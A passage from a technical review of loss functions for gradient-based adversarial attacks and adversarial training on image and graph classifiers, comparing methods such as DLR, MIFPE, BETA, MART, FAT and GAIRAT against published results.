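With two classes and a logit margin $m$, the weight is $1/(1+e^m)$. In single precision, the true class's probability $p$ rounds to exactly 1 once $m$ exceeds about 17, and the gradient with respect to that class's logit becomes zero. The wrong class's probability is still above zero, so part of the gradient can remain until $m$ is much larger. Once the whole gradient rounds to zero, the attack stops changing the image, and the evaluator counts it as robust.

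Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, point out that taking the sign of a gradient doesn't help once it has rounded to zero. They studied targeted attacks, in which the attacker picks a wrong class and lowers its cross-entropy. The gradient is then at full strength while the model is confident in the original class, and vanishes only once the model confidently predicts the target, when the attack has already succeeded. Vanishing gradients are a much bigger problem for untargeted attacks, which can stall at the very start.

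How soon PGD stalls depends on the scale of the logits. If a two-class model has a logit margin of 2 on some image, the gradient weight $1-p$ is 0.12 and PGD works normally. Multiplying all the model's logits by 10 leaves every prediction the same, but raises the margin to 20 and lowers the weight to about $2\times10^{-9}$, which is so small that computing $1-p$ in single precision gives zero.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested this on a defended CIFAR10 model based on "neural level sets". They ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy on the original model and on copies whose logits they had divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. On the original, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack barely worked. Dividing the logits made the attack far stronger, although this doesn't change the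 model's predictions. In their main evaluation, a stronger version of PGD with cross-entropy reduced the model's accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, while a combination of four attacks reduced it to 40.2%.

### The difference-of-logits ratio

Croce and Hein proposed a loss that does not depend on the scale. The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss divides the logit margin by the gap between the highest and the third-highest logits:

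$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_{c^*} - \max_{c\neq c^*} z_c}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_3$ are the classes with the highest and third-highest logits, so the loss requires at least three classes. If the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the first class is the true one, the loss is $-1/2$, and multiplying all three logits by ten doesn't change it. The loss lies between $-1$ and 0 for a correctly classified example and is positive for a misclassified one.

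Differentiating the ratio reveals a weak spot that Croce and Hein do not discuss. For a correct example, the size of the gradient with respect to the true logit is

$$\frac{z_{\pi_2}-z_{\pi_3}}{(z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3})^2}$$

The ratio's derivative with respect to the true logit is 1/4 when the true logit is 2 and the others are 1 and 0, but zero when the others are both 1. When the two leading wrong classes tie, lowering the true logit reduces the numerator and denominator by the same amount and leaves the ratio unchanged, so the attacker gains only by separating the two wrong classes.

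Croce and Hein compared the loss with cross-entropy and the plain margin loss on 43 models trained to resist a maximum change per pixel. (They call the margin loss "CW", although it has no cut-off.) They ran the attacks with ordinary PGD and with their own APGD. The table gives the average accuracy left, using the step size that most often worked best for ordinary PGD:

| Optimiser | Cross-entropy | Plain margin | DLR |
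|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss had several times the effect of changing the optimiser. DLR was more consistent than the margin loss, which was up to 21 points worse on individual models and never more than 5 points better. The three losses hardly differed on models trained against perturbations of limited Euclidean length.

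Much of cross-entropy's deficit comes from a few models on which it fails almost completely. On one defended model with a clean accuracy of 93.5%, APGD reduced accuracy to 89.5% with cross-entropy and to 0.5% with DLR. On the CIFAR10 model of Mądry and colleagues, cross-entropy did slightly better than DLR, reducing accuracy to 44.8% compared with 46.0%. Cross-entropy was also the best of the losses against defences that add randomness to the model.

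Because each loss has its own failures, Croce and Hein combined several attacks in AutoAttack. It runs APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with a version of DLR aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, and one that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. For 48 of 49 defended models, AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 of them the difference was more than 10 points. It has since become the standard way to evaluate such models.

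An attacker can also switch losses partway through a run, and *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes a version of PGD that does this. Alternating cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered accuracy by a further 1.05 points on average, and alternating it with DLR lowered accuracy by a further 1.39.

### Rescaling the logits

If scale is the problem, the attacker can keep cross-entropy and rescale the logits. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies MIFPE, a method that divides all the logits by the gap between the highest two before computing cross-entropy. The gap then equals 1 for every image at every step. The attacker treats the divisor as a constant when differentiating.

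Yu and colleagues also derive a scale that should minimise the effect of rounding errors. They choose the gap $t$ that makes the main term of the gradient as large as possible. With two classes, that means maximising $t/(1+e^t)$, which peaks at about $t=1.28$. At $t=1$ the expression is only 3% below its maximum, which may explain why the refined version, T-MIFPE, adds so little in their experiments.

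They ran each loss for 100 steps, with the same optimiser. TRADES and MMA in the table are variants of adversarial training, and YOPO is a faster way of doing it:

| CIFAR10 model | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.27% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
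| YOPO | 46.05% | 47.02% | 47.55% | 45.08% | 45.08% | 44.83% |
| MMA | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

When each example had its own budget, cross-entropy and the margin loss were within 3 points of each other on 14 of the 15 CIFAR10 models in this group, and cross-entropy was ahead on three. On the remaining model, the level-set model, cross-entropy was 39 points behind. In segmentation, cross-entropy was the weakest loss in almost every case.

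Rescaled cross-entropy came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on the same number of models, 14 of 15, using 100 steps where AutoAttack takes at least 4,900. Yu and colleagues credit more accurate gradients, but that is an unlikely explanation for models whose gradients were far from zero. Rescaling also changes the direction of the gradient. Suppose the true class has a logit of 4 and two wrong classes have logits of 3.8 and 3. The cross-entropy gradient weights the runner-up about 2.2 times as heavily as the third class. Dividing the logits by the gap of 0.2 between the top two raises that ratio to about 55, so the attack concentrates on the class that is easiest to reach. This change of focus probably accounts for some of the gain on ordinary robust models.

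### Maximising an upper bound

The second fault would remain even if computers stored numbers exactly. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that cross-entropy is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, up to a constant. This holds because a misclassified example has $p \le 1/2$, so its cross-entropy is at least $\log 2$.

An upper bound on the error rate is useful to a defender. If the average cross-entropy under the worst perturbations is at most a tenth of $\log 2$, at most a tenth of the examples can be misclassified. An attacker gets no such guarantee, because raising the bound need not raise the error rate. Adversarial training is normally a zero-sum game, in which the attacker maximises the same loss that the defender minimises. Robey and colleagues conclude that the two should optimise different losses, and propose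 a non-zero-sum game instead.

Their first illustration compares two possible outputs of a classifier with ten classes. One perturbation gives the true class a probability of 0.11 and every other class 0.10 or less, so the prediction is correct and the cross-entropy is 2.21. Another gives the true class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51, so the prediction is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first perturbation, even though it leaves the prediction correct.

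The second illustration is a linear classifier with three classes and two inputs:

$$z = (-x_2,\; -x_1,\; x_1)$$

The input is $(0,-1)$, so the logits are 1, 0 and 0, and the first class is the true one. The attacker may move the input by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.8. A perturbation $(\eta_1,\eta_2)$ gives the logits $1-\eta_2$, $-\eta_1$ and $\eta_1$. Raising $\eta_2$ lowers the true logit relative to both wrong ones. Changing $\eta_1$ raises one wrong logit and lowers the other by the same amount.

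Maximising cross-entropy is equivalent to maximising $(e^{\eta_1}+e^{-\eta_1})\,e^{\eta_2}$, which is largest within the budget at $(0, 0.8)$. An attacker who maximises the margin of the third class over the first, $\eta_1+\eta_2-1$, splits the movement equally between the two directions.

| Perturbation | Logits | $p$ of the true class | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 0 | 0.58 | 0.55 | Correct |
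| (0, 0.8), highest cross-entropy | 0.20, 0, 0 | 0.38 | 0.97 | Correct |
| (0.57, 0.57), highest margin | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.92 | Wrong |

The successful perturbation has the lower cross-entropy, so a better optimiser would not help an attacker who maximises that loss.

The example is sound, but the general argument is overstated. Robey and colleagues write that the surrogate loss can be arbitrarily large while the prediction stays correct. For cross-entropy with $K$ classes, the loss on a correct prediction cannot exceed $\log K$, which is 2.30 with ten classes. With two classes, the problem disappears. Cross-entropy is still an upper bound, but it depends only on the margin, so the same perturbation maximises both.

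Even in the three-class example, the failure occurs only in a narrow range of budgets. With a budget below about 0.71, no perturbation changes the prediction, and with a budget above 1, even the cross-entropy maximiser changes it. The failure also depends on the scale of the logits. If they were twice as large, the cross-entropy maximiser would move to about $(0.48, 0.64)$ or its mirror image, both of which are misclassified. Larger logits make cross-entropy behave more like the margin loss, so they help the attacker in exact arithmetic, but in floating-point arithmetic, logits that are too large make the gradient vanish.

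### One attack for each wrong class

An ordinary margin loss already solves the three-class example, but it can still get stuck because it targets whichever wrong class scores highest at the current point. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato et al., 2019) shows this with an input that can move only left or right. Moving right brings one wrong class closer to the true class but never past it within the budget, while moving left lets another wrong class overtake it. An attack that starts on the right moves further right and fails. With two random starts, the attack succeeds 75% of the time.

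MultiTargeted, the remedy proposed by Gowal and colleagues, runs a separate attack for each wrong class and maximises that class's logit minus the true logit. For a linear model and a convex set of perturbations, this always finds an error if one exists. In their test on a million random linear classifiers with three classes, ordinary PGD with two starts found an error in 96.2% of the cases where one existed, and in 92.4% of those where only one wrong class was reachable. MultiTargeted found an error in all of them. The guarantee does not extend to deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues construct cases in which ordinary PGD does better.

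On real models, aiming at one class at a time usually helps. Croce and Hein found that the targeted version of DLR was stronger than the untargeted one in 35 of 36 cases across CIFAR10, CIFAR100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (a large photograph collection). On an MMA-trained model, it lowered accuracy from 50.3% to 41.7%. MMA was also the only CIFAR10 exception for rescaled cross-entropy, so targeting classes separately seems to find errors there that no choice of scale finds. On handwritten digits, the untargeted version was mostly stronger.

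Robey and colleagues arrive at nearly the same attack, which they call BETA, for "best targeted attack":

1. For each wrong class $j$, start from a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Take gradient steps that raise $z_j - z_{c^*}$, and project back into the budget after each one.
3. Compare the final perturbations, and keep the one with the largest margin over the true class.

They prove that if any allowed perturbation causes an error, the best perturbation over all wrong classes does too. They stress that this holds for every model, whereas the theorem of Gowal and colleagues covers only linear ones. But the linear theorem also guarantees that gradient steps will find the error. The general result assumes that the attacker has already found the true maximum for each class, and gradient steps on a deep network may not find it.

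BETA works well as a test of trained models. On nine of the most robust CIFAR10 models, BETA with 30 steps per class left accuracy 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than AutoAttack did, and it was 5.1 times as fast on average. But APGD with the targeted DLR loss, also limited to 30 steps, matched BETA on one model and slightly beat it on the other eight, so the comparison does not show that BETA's objective is better than earlier targeted losses. The strong results for rescaled cross-entropy also count against the idea that attacks fail mainly because they maximise an upper bound.

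### Training on the strongest targeted attack

BETA-AT is adversarial training with BETA as the attack. The attacker maximises the margin, and the defender minimises cross-entropy on the perturbed image. Robey and colleagues also describe a smoother variant, which trains on the perturbations for all the wrong classes and gives more weight to those with larger margins.

They were especially interested in robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack peaks partway through training and then declines. They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and tested it with several attacks. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of these attacks, first at the checkpoint with the best validation result and then at the end of training. MART is another variant of adversarial training.

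| Training method and attack steps | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Under attack, best checkpoint | Under attack, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 | 83.7% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| TRADES, 10 | 81.6% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| MART, 10 | 78.8% | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| BETA-AT, 5 | 87.0% | 41.4% | 41.0% |
| BETA-AT, 10 | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA-AT, 20 | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

BETA-AT lost almost nothing by the end of training, while PGD lost 4 points. At their best checkpoints, the ten-step methods were within about 1.5 points of one another, so saving the best checkpoint gives most of the benefit without changing the attack.

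Robey and colleagues take the lack of a decline as evidence that using the wrong loss in the attack causes overfitting. Their experiment cannot establish that, because BETA-AT also uses far more gradient steps. With ten classes, it runs nine attacks per image, so at ten steps per attack it takes 90 steps, compared with PGD's ten. A fairer control would train against nine restarts of PGD with cross-entropy, or against a single attack with the margin loss, but the comparison includes neither. The evidence also comes from only one small network and one dataset. With 100 classes, the full method would need 99 attacks per image, though an engineer could limit it to the few highest-scoring wrong classes, as Gowal and colleagues suggest for MultiTargeted.

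### Stopping at the first error

An evaluator who only wants to know how many images an attack can make a model misclassify has no reason to keep perturbing an image after the first error. The general PGD procedure that Gowal and colleagues set out therefore checks the 0-1 loss after every step, records any perturbation that causes an error, and can stop there. Later steps could restore the correct label, which was a serious problem for PGD on graphs, but here the recorded perturbation still counts.

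In Croce and Hein's evaluation, the CIFAR10 model of Mądry and colleagues misclassifies about 13% of images before any attack and 56% under AutoAttack. In a single run with a fixed number of steps, stopping at the first error would therefore save roughly 13% to 56% of the steps. Later restarts can skip images that the model misclassified in an earlier run, so with many restarts the saving approaches the upper figure. Stopping early doesn't affect the measured accuracy, but in training it changes the examples that the model learns from.

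The remaining steps go to images that the model still classifies correctly, and many of those classifications will never change. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats the total number of steps as a budget that the images share. At the start of each restart, the method sorts the images by loss, drops those with the lowest loss, and divides the steps equally among the rest. It drops a larger share each time. This resembles the nearness condition for graphs, with computing steps in place of edge flips.

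The method relies on the loss to predict which images will eventually become misclassified. In a test on five models, each attacked for 2,000 steps with the margin loss, the images that ended up misclassified ranked above most of the others throughout, and their rank rose as the attack went on. At 100 steps such an image was only somewhere in the top 60%, so it makes sense to drop only a few images at first. A dropped image counts as robust, so dropping one that would have been misclassified makes the model look slightly more robust than it is.

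The full method reduced accuracy further than earlier attacks on each of nearly 50 defended models, using about a tenth of the steps on average. It also uses the first restart to identify which changes in the model's outputs make good starting points, and reuses them in later restarts, so moving steps away from hard images accounts for only part of the tenfold reduction.

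## Which examples adversarial training should learn from

A defender may need to learn from examples that the model already misclassifies, even though an attacker gains nothing from them. In adversarial training, the attack loss determines the perturbations, and the training loss determines how much each perturbed example counts in the update, so a loss that suits one step may be a poor choice for the other. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers proposed several ways of weighting the examples, but they disagreed about whether misclassified ones should count more or less.

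### The weight $1-p$ in the model's update

Write $\tilde p_i$ for the probability that the model gives the true class on the perturbed version of image $i$, and $\tilde\ell_i$ for the log-odds of that class. The identity that gave the gradient for each edge of a graph also holds for the model's parameters $\theta$:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\sum_i \mathrm{CE}_i = -\sum_i (1-\tilde p_i)\,\frac{\partial\tilde\ell_i}{\partial\theta}$$

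Each image has its own perturbation and therefore its own attack budget, but all the images influence the same set of parameters, so more influence for some means less for others.

The weight $1-\tilde p$ helps as long as the model can learn the heavily weighted images. But an image with a wrong label, or one that looks more like another class, can keep a weight near 1 throughout training. The model can fit it only by bending the decision boundary around it, which uses up capacity and may worsen predictions for similar images. Cross-entropy gives such an image the same weight as a useful one with the same $\tilde p$.

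Adversarial training needs more network capacity than ordinary training. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, trained networks of several sizes on perturbed CIFAR10 images. Networks such as ResNet-18 can fit every training image in ordinary training, but after 100 passes through the data their error on perturbed training images was still well above zero. Much larger networks reduced this error only by a small factor. With perturbations of 16/255, even the error on unperturbed training images hardly reached zero. Longer training might have lowered these errors, so they may reflect too little training as well as too little capacity.

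### MART and misclassified images

MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training) gives extra weight to images that the model gets wrong before any attack. Wang, Zou and colleagues proposed it in 2020 after an experiment described in the survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020). They trained a classifier against 10-step PGD until it classified 87% of its training images correctly. They then took the 13% it got wrong and an equally large sample it got right. Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed during adversarial training greatly reduced the final robustness, but doing the same to the correctly classified sample made little difference.

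The experiment shows that a defender should perturb misclassified images. It doesn't show that they should count for more than cross-entropy already makes them count, which is the step that MART adds. Its loss for one image is

$$\underbrace{-\log \tilde p_{c^*} - \log\big(1-\max_{k\neq c^*}\tilde p_k\big)}_{\text{boosted cross-entropy}} + \lambda\,(1-p_{c^*})\,D(P\|\tilde P)$$

Here $P$ and $\tilde P$ are the model's probabilities on the clean and the perturbed image, and $D$ is the KL divergence between them. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) sets $\lambda$ to 6, following the original paper.

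With two classes, the two logarithmic terms in the boosted cross-entropy are equal, so it is twice the ordinary cross-entropy. With more classes, the second term penalises a high probability on any single wrong class. When the true class has a probability of 0.4, the second term is 0.43 if one wrong class has 0.35, but 0.07 if nine wrong classes share the remaining 0.6 equally.

The factor $1-p_{c^*}$ in the last term favours misclassified images, but the divergence it multiplies often doesn't. If an attack lowers the logit margins of the three examples by 1 each, as before, the divergences are 0.06 for the example at 0.9, 0.12 for the one at 0.55 and 0.03 for the one at 0.1. Multiplied by $1-p$, they become 0.006, 0.055 and 0.031. The uncertain but correct example contributes most, because the model's output barely changes on an image it confidently gets wrong.

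The divergence also doesn't use the true label. For a misclassified image, it mainly rewards the model for predicting the same wrong class on the perturbed version as on the clean one, while the boosted cross-entropy trains the model to predict the correct class. *A3T* (2022) similarly describes the combined effect as filling the space around a misclassified image with samples of both the true class and the wrongly predicted class.

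*A3T* treats these images in the opposite way. It attributes such errors to nearby examples of other classes, which prevent the model from fitting the image. The method creates samples with lower loss, instead of perturbing the image to raise its loss, so that the image has less influence on the decision boundary. MMA, another variant of adversarial training, has a similar effect, though this is not its purpose. It adapts the size of each perturbation to the image's margin, so it hardly perturbs misclassified images.

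Research on provable robustness supports MART. *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization* (2020) finds that misclassified examples strongly affect a network's final robustness, and adds a penalty that keeps the model's output stable around them.

The evidence for MART's weighting is modest. In the comparison by Robey and colleagues, MART was only about one point more robust than standard adversarial training at the best checkpoint, and its clean accuracy was almost five points lower. When models were trained with 500,000 additional images, a MART model kept 56.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a model trained with the TRADES loss kept 59.5%. TRADES also penalises the divergence between clean and perturbed predictions, but gives every image the same weight. Different groups trained the two models, so the weighting may not explain the whole gap.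 Zhang, Zhu and colleagues replaced the factor $1-p$ in MART with their own weights and saw little change in accuracy under PGD.

### Stopping the attack at the boundary

Friendly adversarial training (FAT) changes the perturbation instead of the weight. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, train on perturbed images that the model only just gets wrong. Among the allowed perturbations $\tilde x$ of an image with label $y$, they look for

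$$\arg\min_{\tilde x}\ \mathcal{L}(\tilde x, y)\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathcal{L}(\tilde x,y)-\min_{k}\mathcal{L}(\tilde x,k)\ge\rho$$

If $\mathcal{L}$ is cross-entropy, the difference on the left of the constraint is the highest logit minus the true class's logit. The constraint therefore requires a logit margin of $-\rho$ or lower, and the minimisation picks the mildest error that meets it. In practice, PGD stops $\tau$ steps after the first error, or uses all its steps if no error occurs.

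Stopping the attack early evens out the weights in the update. With two classes, an image just past the boundary has a weight of about 0.5, however far a full attack would have pushed it. But when $\tau = 0$, the attack stops before its first step on any image that the model already misclassifies. FAT then trains on those images unperturbed, which greatly reduced robustness in the MART experiment. The usual schedule partly avoids this by raising $\tau$ during training.

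Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compared FAT with standard adversarial training on a large CIFAR10 network. FAT raised clean accuracy from 86.9% to 89.2%. Accuracy under 20-step PGD was almost the same, at 51.2% with FAT and 52.0% with the standard method. Under PGD+, a stronger version with five random starts of 40 steps each, FAT's accuracy was 46.1%, compared with 51.3%. These figures are for each method's best checkpoint, chosen by accuracy under the 20-step attack. At the end of training, the two methods were within half a point of each other under both attacks. FAT therefore improves clean accuracy, but testing with a weak attack can miss part of the accompanying loss in robustness.

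### Weighting by the number of attack steps

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues draw a different conclusion from limited capacity. Their method, GAIRAT, spends the model's capacity on images near the decision boundary and largely ignores the rest. They measure an image's distance to the boundary by $\kappa$, the number of PGD steps for which the model still classifies it correctly. With $K$ steps in all, each image's cross-entropy gets the weight

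$$w = \frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

The engineer then rescales the weights so that they average 1. This $\tanh$ is applied to a count of steps, so it isn't directly related to the tanh margin loss. With $K=10$ and $\lambda=0$, an image that the attack flips after three steps has a weight of 0.98 before rescaling, and one that it flips after seven has a weight of 0.02. An image that the attack fails to flip in ten steps has a weight of about 0.00005, so it contributes almost nothing to training.

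Cross-entropy already gives more weight to harder images, but Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argue that this isn't enough in adversarial training. A model that trains on loss-maximising perturbations learns to avoid very large losses, so the size of the loss becomes a poor guide to which images matter, which they call the "blocking effect". They also connect their method, GAIRAT, to robust overfitting. As training went on, more and more images stayed correctly classified through every step of the attack, and these secure images began to dominate training at the expense of the vulnerable ones. GAIRAT reduced the error on perturbed test images while increasing it on perturbed training images.

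The three examples show how these methods differ. Suppose each attack step lowers an example's logit margin by 0.25 and a full attack has ten steps. The weights in the model's update, before any rescaling, are then as follows:

| Method | $p=0.90$ | $p=0.55$ | $p=0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| FAT, $\tau=0$ | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| GAIRAT, $\lambda=0$ | 0.0002 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

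The example at 0.9 stays correctly classified for nine attack steps, so GAIRAT discards it. The example at 0.1 was misclassified before the attack began, so $\kappa=0$ and it gets the full weight. GAIRAT therefore measures distance only on the correct side of the boundary, as do the weights from certified robustness in graph poisoning. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that an engineer might want to discard images far on the wrong side as outliers, but they chose to give all misclassified images a large weight, so GAIRAT saves capacity only on easy images, not on hopeless ones.

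MAIL, a related method introduced in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), bases its weights on the margin over probabilities instead of a step count. The margin is continuous, while a count of ten steps has only eleven possible values. The margin also distinguishes a narrow error from a confident one, both of which have $\kappa = 0$.

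### Weak attacks and GAIRAT's apparent robustness

The first results for GAIRAT looked strong. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR10 at the best checkpoint. GAIR-TRADES adds GAIRAT's weights to TRADES. TRADES and GAIR-TRADES both use a slightly larger network.

| Training method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 86.9% | 52.0% | 51.3% |
| GAIRAT | 85.8% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
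| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.4% | 54.3% |
| GAIR-TRADES | 87.0% | 63.3% | 56.8% |

The stronger attack, PGD+, already narrowed the lead from 5.9 points to 4.3 for GAIRAT and from 6.9 to 2.4 for GAIR-TRADES, although the weights helped more under PGD+ than under the weaker attack when combined with FAT. An appendix to the paper shows that the advantage disappeared under Carlini and Wagner's attack, where ResNet-18 models trained with GAIRAT and with the standard method both fell to around 40%.

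Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, then showed that PGD itself could remove the advantage. They multiplied the model's logits by a constant before computing cross-entropy, tried constants from 0.01 to 100, and found that 10 did the most damage to GAIRAT. The unscaled figures below are those that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues reported for the end of training:

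| Training method | PGD, 20 steps | Same, logits × 10 | PGD+ | Same, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.7% | 52.6% | 46.1% | 50.0% |
| FAT | 46.8% | 68.6% | 45.8% | 69.3% |
| GAIRAT | 53.8% | 43.9% | 50.3% | 43.3% |

Rescaling strengthened the attack on GAIRAT but weakened it on the other two models. Under the most effective attack on each model, standard training keeps 46.1% accuracy, FAT 45.8% and GAIRAT 43.3%. GAIRAT drops from first place to last, although it is still far more robust than an undefended model.

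Hitaj and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking, meaning that training weakened the gradient the attack follows, and say that the larger logits restored it. That explanation is incomplete, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign, and multiplying a confident model's logits makes the gradient more likely to round to zero. A change in the gradient's direction fits better, though Hitaj and colleagues did not test this. GAIRAT stops training on an image once it is reasonably secure, so the model's logits probably stay close together and cross-entropy spreads the attack over several wrong classes. Multiplying the logits focuses the attack on the strongest wrong class, as rescaling does in MIFPE. The Carlini-Wagner attack also concentrates on that class, and it too removed GAIRAT's advantage.

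Running PGD for more steps would not have exposed the problem. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues increased it to 100 steps and found that its results had converged. Hitaj and colleagues report that even 200 small steps barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy. PGD had reached roughly the highest cross-entropy it could, but other perturbations caused more errors.

MAIL seems to share the weakness. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) repeated the test with multipliers of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, and found that the accuracy of both GAIRAT and MAIL tended to fall as the multiplier rose. The paper suggests that researchers designed the earlier methods to do well against PGD because AutoAttack was still fairly new. The paper's own method, SOVR, had the lowest accuracy in one of these tests, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was lower still. Rescaled PGD is therefore not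 the strongest attack, and a defence that withstands it may still be weak.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues concede that GAIRAT does not resist all attacks equally well, and reply that training against one kind of attack cannot be expected to stop every other kind. In a later version, GAIR-RST, they train on two perturbed copies of each image, one from PGD and one from the Carlini-Wagner attack. Vulnerable images count mainly through the first copy and secure images through the second:

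$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y)+\beta\big[w\,D_{\mathrm{PGD}}+(1-w)\,D_{\mathrm{CW}}\big]$$

With the 500,000 extra images, this model kept 59.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 59.5% for RST, which uses the same images and the TRADES loss. The repair works, but it gives up the original idea of ignoring secure images. The two weights for each image add up to 1, so $w$ only determines which attack perturbs it. A gain of 0.1 points is also little reason to prefer the more complicated method.

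A more recent paper, *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024), divides correctly classified images into two groups, by whether the attack succeeds, and misclassified images into three, by how the model classifies the perturbed version. It tracks the size of each group during training. MART, by contrast, treats all images with the same clean $p$ alike, whatever the attack does to them.

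### When the training attack has a shared budget

In adversarial training on a graph, the attack loss affects which nodes the model learns to defend. An attack that maximises cross-entropy uses many of its flips on nodes that the model already misclassifies, leaving many correctly classified nodes unperturbed. The MART experiment suggests that perturbing misclassified examples can be valuable, but it used images, where all the other examples could still be perturbed. On a graph, flips used on misclassified nodes leave fewer for the rest, so the image results don't establish which nodes a training attack should target.

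Early results on graphs don't settle the question either. Xu and colleagues trained against PGD with cross-entropy and reported better robustness, but Gosch and colleagues trace most of the gain to self-training, in which a first model guesses the labels of the unlabelled nodes and a second model trains on all the nodes using those guesses. In the earlier experiments, the unlabelled nodes included the test nodes, which the first model saw in the clean graph, so a model could be perfectly robust by remembering its answers. Gosch and colleagues trained such a model on Cora, and its accuracy fell only from 82.0% to 81.7% when PGD changed as many edges as the graph contains.

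They therefore removed the test nodes from the training graph and started again. They made two further changes:

- **A more flexible model.** GPRGNN first processes each node's own features, then combines them with those of nodes up to ten steps away. It learns how much each distance should count, so it can adapt to the perturbations it sees in training.
- **A limit for each node.** Their attack, LR-BCD, usually allows changes to at most half of a node's edges, rounded down, as well as limiting the total. It sorts the candidate flips by value and accepts them from the top, skipping or reducing any that would exceed a limit.

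Limiting the edge flips at each node changes what the model learns. Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN on a small social network, once with only a limit on total flips and once with both limits. With only the total limit, the model learned to ignore the edges almost completely, which made it robust to edge flips but wasted the information in the graph, whereas with both limits it still used the edges. Under the limit for each node, a node with two or three edges can take part in only one flip, and a node with one edge can't take part in any.

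When the budget is tight, LR-BCD leaves the highest flip values unchanged, unlike the usual projection in PGD. Masked cross-entropy might therefore work better with LR-BCD than it did with PGD, though Gosch and colleagues used the tanh margin loss.

Gosch and colleagues also used the tanh margin loss to update the model. With this loss, the model learns mostly from nodes near the decision boundary and very little from confident errors, the opposite of what MART recommends. Croce and colleagues expected a loss whose gradient fades on confident errors to be a poor choice for training segmentation models. Gosch and colleagues still got good results, perhaps because a new model has small margins, so every node has a substantial weight at the start. They also left the graph unperturbed for the first ten passes to make training more stable.

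The table gives accuracy after LR-BCD changed 25% of the edges. The models with adversarial training faced the same attack in training, with a budget of 20%, and also used self-training:

| Model and training | Citeseer | Cora | Cora-ML | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary | 45.3% | 47.9% | 48.5% | 52.8% |
| GCN, self-training | 54.5% | 57.3% | 55.8% | 57.9% |
| GCN, adversarial training | 56.2% | 58.3% | 59.4% | 60.7% |
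| GPRGNN, ordinary | 50.8% | 61.7% | 57.0% | 54.0% |
| GPRGNN, self-training | 63.7% | 67.6% | 65.5% | 61.8% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial training | 70.1% | 70.0% | 74.4% | 74.7% |

On Citeseer, the best model is 24.8 points ahead of an ordinary GCN, but a GPRGNN with self-training alone is already 18.4 points ahead. Adversarial training adds 2 to 13 points to a self-trained GPRGNN, but only 1 to 4 to a self-trained GCN. The architecture seems to determine how much a model can learn from the attack. The smaller gains are uncertain because the results come from three random splits and have standard errors of up to about 4 points.

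Gosch and colleagues did not use self-training on arXiv, whose training nodes all have labels, and the benefit there was much smaller. Adversarial training with LR-BCD raised GPRGNN's accuracy from 52.3% to 53.5% when the same attack changed 10% of the edges. The same training lowered accuracy from 50.3% to 48.4% against PR-BCD, which has no per-node limit.

### Whether the attack loss made the difference

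Gosch and colleagues varied the architecture, the use of self-training and the limits on the attack, but kept the tanh margin loss throughout. Their results show that adversarial training with this loss can work on graphs, but not whether using cross-entropy in the attack would have produced a weaker model. A direct test would change the attack loss and keep everything else the same, including the training loss.

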